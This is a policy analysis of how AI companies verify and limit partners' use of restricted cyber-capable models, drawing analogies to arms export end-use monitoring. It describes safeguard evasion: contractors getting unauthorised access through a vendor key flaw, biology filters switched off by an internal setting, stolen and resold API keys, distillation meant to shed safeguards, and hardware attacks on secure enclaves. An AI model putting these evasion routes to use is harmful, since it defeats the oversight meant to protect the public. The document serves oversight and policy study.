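Even with this proof, a customer must trust the chip's manufacturer and, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes, the abuse-monitoring system itself. Attestation shows which program ran, but a badly designed monitor will miss the same attacks on secure hardware as on any other. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the monitor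 must change as attackers find ways around it, and someone must examine each new version before customers have good reason to trust it.

### Who has examined the companies?

The weaknesses in American weapons monitoring are public largely because GAO and the inspectors general could read the government's files, interview its staff and compare what they found with the rules. Trusted-access programmes have no equivalent auditors. Outsiders have examined the models and some of the companies' safety work, but apparently nobody has published an independent audit of what approved partners do with their access.

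Government institutes mostly test models. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, for example, shows what the model might do but not how partners are using it. The US government helps Anthropic vet some partners, but vetting happens before a partner uses the restricted capabilities.

Anthropic planned an independent review with METR of the break-ins during its own cybersecurity tests, which did not involve customers' use. Before METR reached any conclusions, Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while gathering records for the review. An audit of partners' use might similarly lead an AI company to examine its alerts because it expects auditors to ask about them.

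OpenAI went further in November 2026 by inviting four outside organisations to work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and says they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The work on monitoring comes closest to end-use verification. An assessor could find out, for instance, whether OpenAI's systems detect a staged attack, but that is different from checking which partners those systems have flagged and what OpenAI did about them. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but OpenAI chose the assessors, whereas the State Department cannot choose whether GAO audits it.

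### What the law requires

The law does not fill this gap. Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice. All of them depend on the computing power used to train a model, and none imposes obligations based on the computing power used to run it. The AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But that duty applies only once an incident is known, so it helps little when the evidence is in a customer's storage and the customer has not told anyone.

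American law requires AI companies to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention. So legislators can make an exception to a privacy promise when they consider the harm serious enough. An equivalent duty for cyberattacks would be harder to write, because a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image on sight but would need to know what the client agreed to before judging whether a penetration test was authorised.

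A customer's regulator may have better access to usage records than the AI company's regulator does. If a bank keeps its Claude records in its own cloud account, bank examiners could ask the bank for them directly. Penetration-testing firms, which get access to much more dangerous capabilities, often have no comparable supervisor.

### How an outside audit could work

An audit is harder to arrange when customers hold the logs, because the AI company cannot hand over conversations it does not have. The company could make inspection a condition of access, as Germany does by having arms buyers agree to inspections in the end-use certificate. Law firms and banks would object to a stranger reading everything, but they might accept an auditor with the right clearance who looked only at records from the team with special access.

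The auditor could choose some partners at random and others because of their alerts, and report the two groups separately. For each penetration-testing firm, it would compare the addresses in a sample of the model's tool calls with the permissions signed by clients. It would also check what the firm and the AI company did after each serious alert. The auditor could also arrange with one manager at a partner to stage a theft of credentials, and see whether the partner's security team noticed.

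Cloud providers could do part of this work. Ansari cites an argument by Heim and colleagues that companies selling computing power could act as record-keepers and verifiers for governments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft will store many of the customer-held logs, so they could confirm whether someone had deleted a file or changed a lock. But all three also sell access to Claude and were launch partners in Project Glasswing, so someone with less at stake should decide whether a partner broke the rules.

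## How has restricted AI access reached people who were not approved?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which was meant to limit Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen.

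### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group had access. Most other details come only from the unnamed person. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes the story at length, says the group looks for information about unreleased models. One member had worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group combined this access with an informed guess about where Anthropic kept the new model. The unnamed person said the group avoided cybersecurity requests and built simple websites instead, hoping Anthropic would not notice.

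At first, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in August in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate examples for AI training. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the contractors went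 through the vendor's environment, not the system that serves customers.

The month, the model, the duration and the kind of supplier all match Bloomberg's story, so this is almost certainly the same case, although the two accounts differ in some details.

| | Bloomberg's source, April | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Forum members, one with a contractor's access | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
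| Route | Existing permissions and a guess at the model's location | A key obtained through a flaw in a vendor platform |
| Duration | From 7 April until at least Bloomberg's report | About two weeks for Mythos Preview |
| Use | Simple websites, no cybersecurity requests | Use outside the contractors' assigned work |
| Other models | Several unreleased ones | Others, over several weeks |

Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards and judged the risk to be low, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic therefore had records of the use, but apparently nobody looked at them until the tip arrived.

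### Which control should have caught it?

The forum members used Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval. The case fits better as a security violation by the vendor, whose platform let its own workers obtain the key, than as a transfer violation. No approved holder seems to have passed the model on, because these contractors apparently had no approval to use it themselves. Anthropic shares the blame because it had given the vendor's platform a route to the model. If the worker in Bloomberg's account did have permission to use Mythos Preview and let friends in, that worker also committed a transfer violation.

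No Glasswing partner seems to have been involved in this leak, so even a perfect system for checking partners would have missed it. Similarly, inspecting a foreign army's storeroom would not reveal a theft from the factory that made the weapons.

David Lindner, a security chief interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports his view, since if 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success.

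Filters that look for dangerous requests could not have caught this group, because building a simple website is not dangerous. Separate permissions for each model might have stopped it. If the vendor's workers had no task involving Mythos Preview, no key they could reach should have given access to it. If some workers did have such a task, Anthropic could have used software to check every hour that the people using the model were the people assigned to it, much as an inspector checks missiles against a list of serial numbers.

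### 50,000 contractors without biology filters

The Risk Report disclosed a much larger gap in the same supply chain. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic now says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

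The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the recording of anything they would have flagged. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message the contractors had sent.

| Flagged as high risk | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
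| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the 62 conversations and found no clear misuse, although a few could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes. This finding is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises such requests. Staff also read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, but these came from the safety exercises, so they would not show what Sonnet 5 had missed elsewhere. Anthropic said that discovering this gap made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely.

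### Stolen keys

Criminals have also got access by stealing it from customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents the most notable cases, so it cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took API keys from several companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and mixed the requests in with those of the keys' real owners.

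Anthropic explains that a stolen API key gives a thief something to sell, computing that someone else pays for, and cover, because the attack appears in the logs as the customer's activity. The cover would be even better if the key belonged to an approved penetration-testing firm, because requests about hacking are normal for such a firm. A physical security key doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a person's login, not an API key stored in a program.

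Some thieves specifically want restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal got an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal the keys it held, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal used more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says other groups have looked for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

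The same criminal had a way around identity checks at other online services. Victims completed a genuine check through a fake page, and the criminal then took over the verified session. If this worked against an AI company, the company would have the victim's passport on file while someone else used the account.

According to rud.is, the Risk Report says that intruders have used compromised customer accounts to attack those customers, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This supports Anthropic's case for keeping logs, at least for honest customers.

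### Resold access

Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when it stops working. Other resellers open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen credit cards. Some also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold access to a different model as "Claude" and stole its buyers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

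Customers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, secretly passed requests for its own Kimi model to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. That customer was unknowingly using Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

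These cases involved models on general sale. A trusted-access partner that resold its access would break an explicit ban, and would be easier to identify because the company has verified it. But if the partner's staff passed on outsiders' requests a few at a time, those requests might look like ordinary work.

### Illicit distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

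Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can pass on a restricted model's knowledge without its safeguards. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cyber work even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Filtering out dangerous requests therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because much of what the student model learns is general reasoning.

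Between February and September 2026 Anthropic disrupted campaigns that it attributes to seven laboratories based in China. It published totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
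| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. But its account includes a detail unfavorable to its own older models. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, the public line with the strictest safeguards, but gave up when those safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

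The September report says at the start that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apparently the attempt on Fable. Anthropic also says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

An approved partner could copy a model much less conspicuously than these laboratories did. rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users. The daily number of transcripts each would need to produce over 30 days is:

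**10,000 ÷ (75 × 30) ≈ 4.4**

That is a normal day's work for a penetration tester. The whole firm would produce about 330 transcripts a day, far below even Xiaomi's average, so an alarm set to catch the big campaigns would miss it. The firm's transcripts might not teach a student model much, since Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning to make copying harder. But the Risk Report describes Anthropic's defences against distillation as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

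Distillation was also thezvi's main worry about the contractors who reached Mythos Preview. With an API key and a simple program, they could have collected 10,000 transcripts well within two weeks. No evidence has emerged that they did, and Anthropic would probably have noticed such a large number of requests when it reviewed the logs.

### Little misuse or little detection?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an approved partner deliberately misusing restricted access from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's September statement implies that the company had not caught a Glasswing partner misusing Mythos, or at least that it did not include such a case in the statement. The statement doesn't rule out that a penetration tester misused an Opus model after Anthropic loosened the filters for them.

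A good professional record would not rule this out. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts recent public credit for finding a flaw as one credential from established testing firms.

The restricted models also had little time to appear in the September report. It covers nine months, but partners had Mythos Preview for fewer than five of them, and the public had Fable for fewer than three. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, but the last of those bans was in March 2026, before either model was available.

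How much the absence of cases proves depends on how good the detection is. If n partners misuse their access, and the company has the same independent chance d of catching each one, the chance that it catches none is:

**(1 − d)ⁿ**

Suppose ten partners are misusing a model. If a company has a 50% chance of catching each one, it will miss all ten only about 0.1% of the time, so finding nothing would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. If the chance is 10%, it will miss all ten about 35% of the time, and finding nothing would be much weaker evidence. Neither company appears to have published its chance of catching a partner who misuses its model.

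Anthropic's record of detecting incidents is a reason for caution. It learned of the contractors' access from an outsider. After its models broke into real systems during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. According to rud.is, the tests ran on internal traffic, and an automated monitor read only 0.2% of that traffic. Anthropic by contrast runs its classifiers on all of its partners' traffic, but they are poor at telling an authorised attack from a crime. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* argued that other groups could have reached Mythos Preview without anyone knowing. The known group was exposed because someone talked to a reporter.

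There are also good reasons to expect little misuse so far. The early partners were few, the company knew who they were, and a firm such as Cisco or JPMorganChase would risk far more than it could gain by attacking strangers. Criminals also had no pressing need for Mythos, since they did a great deal of damage with Claude models on general sale. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records.

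## Which approved partners can the AI company not observe?

An AI company can observe its partners when it runs the model for them and knows who they are. But military and intelligence agencies use models on classified networks that the company can't reach, and a customer that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines. Security firms also build models into services for clients the company has never vetted.

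### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the department has revealed that the company can see little of this use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block a request.

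Much of this account comes from Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who had a reason to play down the company's control. But the government offered no evidence against it and later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. The department presumably wants this arrangement because its prompts could reveal targets and sources.

Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore only promises. In January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the order, the department's "platform partners", the companies whose systems supply Claude to the military, had agreed to these terms. Intermediaries had thus accepted limits on what the end user could do.

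The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance, a more thorough check than Anthropic could make of the Pentagon.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The public knows less about how agencies use Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. It tried the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive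 cyber ops* says that they adapt the model and support its use, which could include breaking into Chinese or Iranian networks, but that it is unclear whether they take part in live operations.

Intelligence agencies used Mythos to test their own classified systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the unnamed official who described the test said the model found weaknesses within hours, not that it exploited them. Some accounts exaggerate what happened. Senator Mark Warner, for example, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

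If the NSA does use Mythos to attack foreign networks, Anthropic may have permitted that use. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing for defensive work, but its January terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations. Nobody has published the terms that cover the NSA's use of Mythos. The presence of Anthropic's engineers suggests the company knows about the work and accepts it.

Those engineers may see a good deal, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from reporting it to Anthropic's misuse investigators. They also have a conflict of interest, because their job includes making the model useful to the customer. The American trade officers who inspected firearms buyers while recruiting them for a gun show had a similar conflict.

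The government also influences who else gets the model. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Officials worried about misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to add users without slowing the service for government, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. Within government, many civilian agencies were still waiting for access or guidance when intelligence agencies already had the model, Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* reported. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

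### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

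Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the Pentagon argued the bans were too vague for it to know in advance what it could do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Having to make that call would be hard to accept in the middle of a battle. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or condition access creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

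Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. His reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's warning about what its product can safely do. The ban on surveillance went further, because Anthropic also objected to the use itself.

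One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the end use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identify the contractor as Palantir, which supplies software to the military, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael still cited the question as grounds for the designation, writing that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

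A foreign army that buys American missiles agrees, as a term of the sale, to answer American officials' questions about what happened to the missiles. Anthropic seems to have had no comparable agreement. Without one, a supplier that tries to find out how a government uses its product may look like it is preparing to interfere.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law concerned covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

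On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch" but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Gregory Katsas had raised this at the hearing, saying AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the majority opinion, Katsas also warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

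Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

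New versions of a model give an AI company some of the leverage that spare parts give an arms exporter, because the customer will eventually need them. Anthropic had less leverage because its customer was also its government, which could punish it under domestic law. A government that sells fighter jets doesn't face that risk from a buyer when it withholds parts. Competition also weakened Anthropic's position, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic still had some bargaining power, because other agencies wanted Mythos badly enough to keep negotiating.

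A company can refuse to sell to its own government if it accepts the consequences, but once it has sold a model for a classified network, it cannot tell whether the government respects the limits on its use. Someone inside the government would have to check. An inspector general with the right clearance could read the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see and examine the prompts behind the highest ones. That would work only if the inspector were independent of the officials who use the model and the contract still contained limits to check against.

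### Weights on a customer's own machines

Any customer that holds an ordinary copy of a model's weights has similar freedom. It can remove the monitoring software, delete the logs and ignore a notice that its access has ended. It can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

Secure hardware can restore some control, and suitable chips are already on sale. The AI company encrypts the weights before delivery, and its server sends the key only after remote attestation shows that the customer's machine is running the approved software, including a monitor. The chips then decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the customer can't access. If each key expires after 30 days, the company can end access by not sending another. The monitor could also send the company a signed summary of its alerts without revealing the prompts.

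This protection is weaker against an owner who physically attacks the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the computer's memory. A customer that stole the right key could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, receive the weights and copy them. A bank is unlikely to try this, but a foreign intelligence agency might, as might a criminal who had broken into a partner's data centre.

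Expiring keys are also awkward on a classified network, because a machine with no outside connection cannot contact the company's server to get a new one. Someone could carry each new key in by hand. If the customer runs its own key server, the company can no longer end the customer's access.

The legal problem may be harder than the technical one. The appeals court read the supply-chain law to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function. An expiring key gives the supplier that power. A company might avoid the problem if the government consented to the key in writing and agreed on a way to renew it during an emergency, but the Pentagon's position in 2026 suggests it would refuse.

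### One chain from Anthropic to a stolen file

The companies that gain most from restricted cyber models often sell security to others. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Cloudflare among the first members of its programme. Under Daybreak, they may not pass that access on to clients. OpenAI also offers Daybreak models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which can put a cloud company between OpenAI and the approved partner.

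Suppose a security firm gets Mythos through Amazon and builds it into a code-scanning product, which Anthropic approves. Clients upload their code and receive a list of flaws, but cannot write prompts. An employee of one client uploads code stolen from a competitor, planning to use the flaws to break into the competitor's systems.

| Organisation | Whose identity it can verify | Records it would normally hold | Whom it can cut off |
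|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The security firm | Prompts and answers, for 30 days | The firm, and with it every client |
| Amazon | The firm, as a cloud customer | Account and billing records | The firm's cloud account |
| Security firm | Its staff and clients | Which client uploaded which code | Any client |
| Client | Its employees | Which employee logged in | Any employee |

If an employee of a security firm's client uploads stolen code, Anthropic can read it, but every upload arrives through the firm's account, and the code may contain no sign that the uploader doesn't own it. The firm knows which client sent the code and has no particular reason to doubt that client. Only the client can easily identify the employee.

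Anthropic would probably learn of the theft only if the client noticed it and told the firm, and the firm then told Anthropic. If each of these had an even chance of happening, a figure invented for this example, the chance that the news reached Anthropic would be:

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%**

If the client's managers had ordered the theft, the chance would be close to zero. Contractors can make the chain of access longer, as happened when Mythos Preview leaked through a data-labelling vendor.

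The firm could improve these odds by labeling each request with a code number for the client, without revealing the client's name. Anthropic could then notice if one client's uploads looked different from the rest and ask the firm about that client. It could also block that client alone, whereas cutting off the whole firm might leave hundreds of innocent clients unprotected. An auditor could check the code numbers against the firm's contracts.

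Long supply chains are hard to trace even for a customer with great power over its suppliers. Defence contractors sell the Pentagon products that contain Claude or were made with its help. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use by every main contractor. The Pentagon had an interest in calling that task impractical, and Lin found no sign in the record that it had seriously considered narrower measures. Still, an AI company would find the task harder because it has no authority over its customers' suppliers.

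### Consent to pass it on

When a foreign government asks for American consent to transfer a weapon, the United States can examine the new recipient and ask it for the same promises the first government made. Anthropic approves each client service separately for a similar purpose, but the approval apparently covers the service as a whole, so Anthropic does not need to know each client's name. No government vouches for those clients, and a small company can disappear much more easily than a foreign army.

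Consent to a transfer is of limited use if nobody records where the goods went, as happened with some of the American weapons that other countries passed to Ukraine. A security firm could create the same gap in the records by adding clients after Anthropic approves its product.

How much an AI company needs to know about those clients depends on what they receive. A code scanner that returns only a list of flaws gives a thief limited help, and requiring approval for every customer would delay a useful product. A service that sends its clients working exploits is closer to re-exporting missiles, so the AI company has good reason to ask for each client's name and approve the client before the first delivery.

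## How quickly can access be withdrawn, and who decides?

An AI company can withdraw hosted access within hours. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off the contractors who were using Mythos Preview without permission within 90 minutes of learning about them. In June, after an order from the US government, it switched off two models for every customer worldwide in about five hours. No exporter can disarm a foreign army that quickly, but a partner that loses access to a model keeps everything the model has already produced for it.

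### Keys, sessions, accounts and cloud copies

A partner may have several routes to the model, and the company has to close all of them. Software that connects with an API key loses access as soon as the company cancels the key. A person who logs in receives a session token, a temporary pass that replaces typing the password each time. Some systems accept a token until it expires, so changing the password may not remove an intruder who is already logged in. The company must also end the session. An agent may also continue a task it has already begun unless the company stops it.

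If the company suspects the whole organisation, it can suspend the organisation's account and every key and session under it. But the partner may also reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

Cutting off one person or project harms honest users less, but it requires records that distinguish that person or project from the rest. The June order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

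### What a cut-off cannot recall

The United States cannot make a buyer return weapons. It can only stop further sales, spare parts and maintenance, which will eventually ground a fighter jet but hardly affects a rifle.

An AI company can stop all further use of a hosted model, but the model's past answers, like rifles, keep working without the supplier. The partner keeps the flaws it found, the attack code it received, whatever its staff learned, and any model it trained on the answers.

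A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it, and the AI company can speed up the fix by warning the software's owner. A method for making a toxin stays dangerous for much longer, because the human body can't be fixed the way software can.

### Harm before and after the cut-off

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee of an approved testing firm uses a model to write four attack programs a day for criminals. The AI company notices after 10 days and takes another half a day to cut off the account. Each program works for 30 days, until the software's owner fixes the flaw. A rough measure of the danger is the number of days the criminals hold each working program, added up over all the programs.

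| Stage | Programs written | Program-days of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before detection (10 days) | 40 | 200 |
| Detection to cut-off (half a day) | 2 | 20 |
| After cut-off | 0 | 1,040 |
| Total | 42 | 1,260 |

The total is 42 programs times 30 days, or 1,260 program-days. During the first 10 days the criminals' stock grows from 0 to 40 programs, averaging 20, which gives 200 program-days. More than four-fifths of the danger comes after the company has cut off the account.

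The company could improve its response in several ways.

| Change | Total program-days |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,260 |
| Cut off the account at the moment of detection | 1,200 |
| Detect the misuse after 5 days | 660 |
| Warn software owners, who fix the flaws within 5 days of cut-off | 430 |

In this example, warning the owners helps most and a faster cut-off helps least. To warn them, the company needs logs that show which flaws the employee found and that the employee's firm cannot delete or lock. The measure leaves out damage the criminals have already done, such as stealing medical records, which no warning can undo. The half-day delay would also matter far more if an agent were attacking a power grid when the company noticed.

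### The White House and the list of partners

Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners itself, but the government soon wanted a role in choosing them. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the government objected in the spring to adding about 70 more partners. The objection seems to have been informal.

On 2 June Anthropic announced 150 new partners, bringing the total to about 200, and declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

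The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed the same day, set out a voluntary process for such releases. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

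Lobbying had reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, so the process was not ready when the government first needed one, ten days later.

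By then the two sides were already arguing about partners. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic then told officials it had admitted about 50 more, but took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

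That company was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. The White House asked Anthropic to cut off its access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom has only seven employees in China, but its parent, SK Group, has extensive business there. The carrier denied any Chinese connection, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

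Whether or not the suspicion was fair, Anthropic withdrew one partner's access without affecting the others. The government was also reasonable to want the partners' names, since an arms exporter would be unlikely to license a sale to 50 unnamed buyers.

### Eighteen days in June

The next intervention was much broader. The times below are US Eastern time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
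| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
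| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

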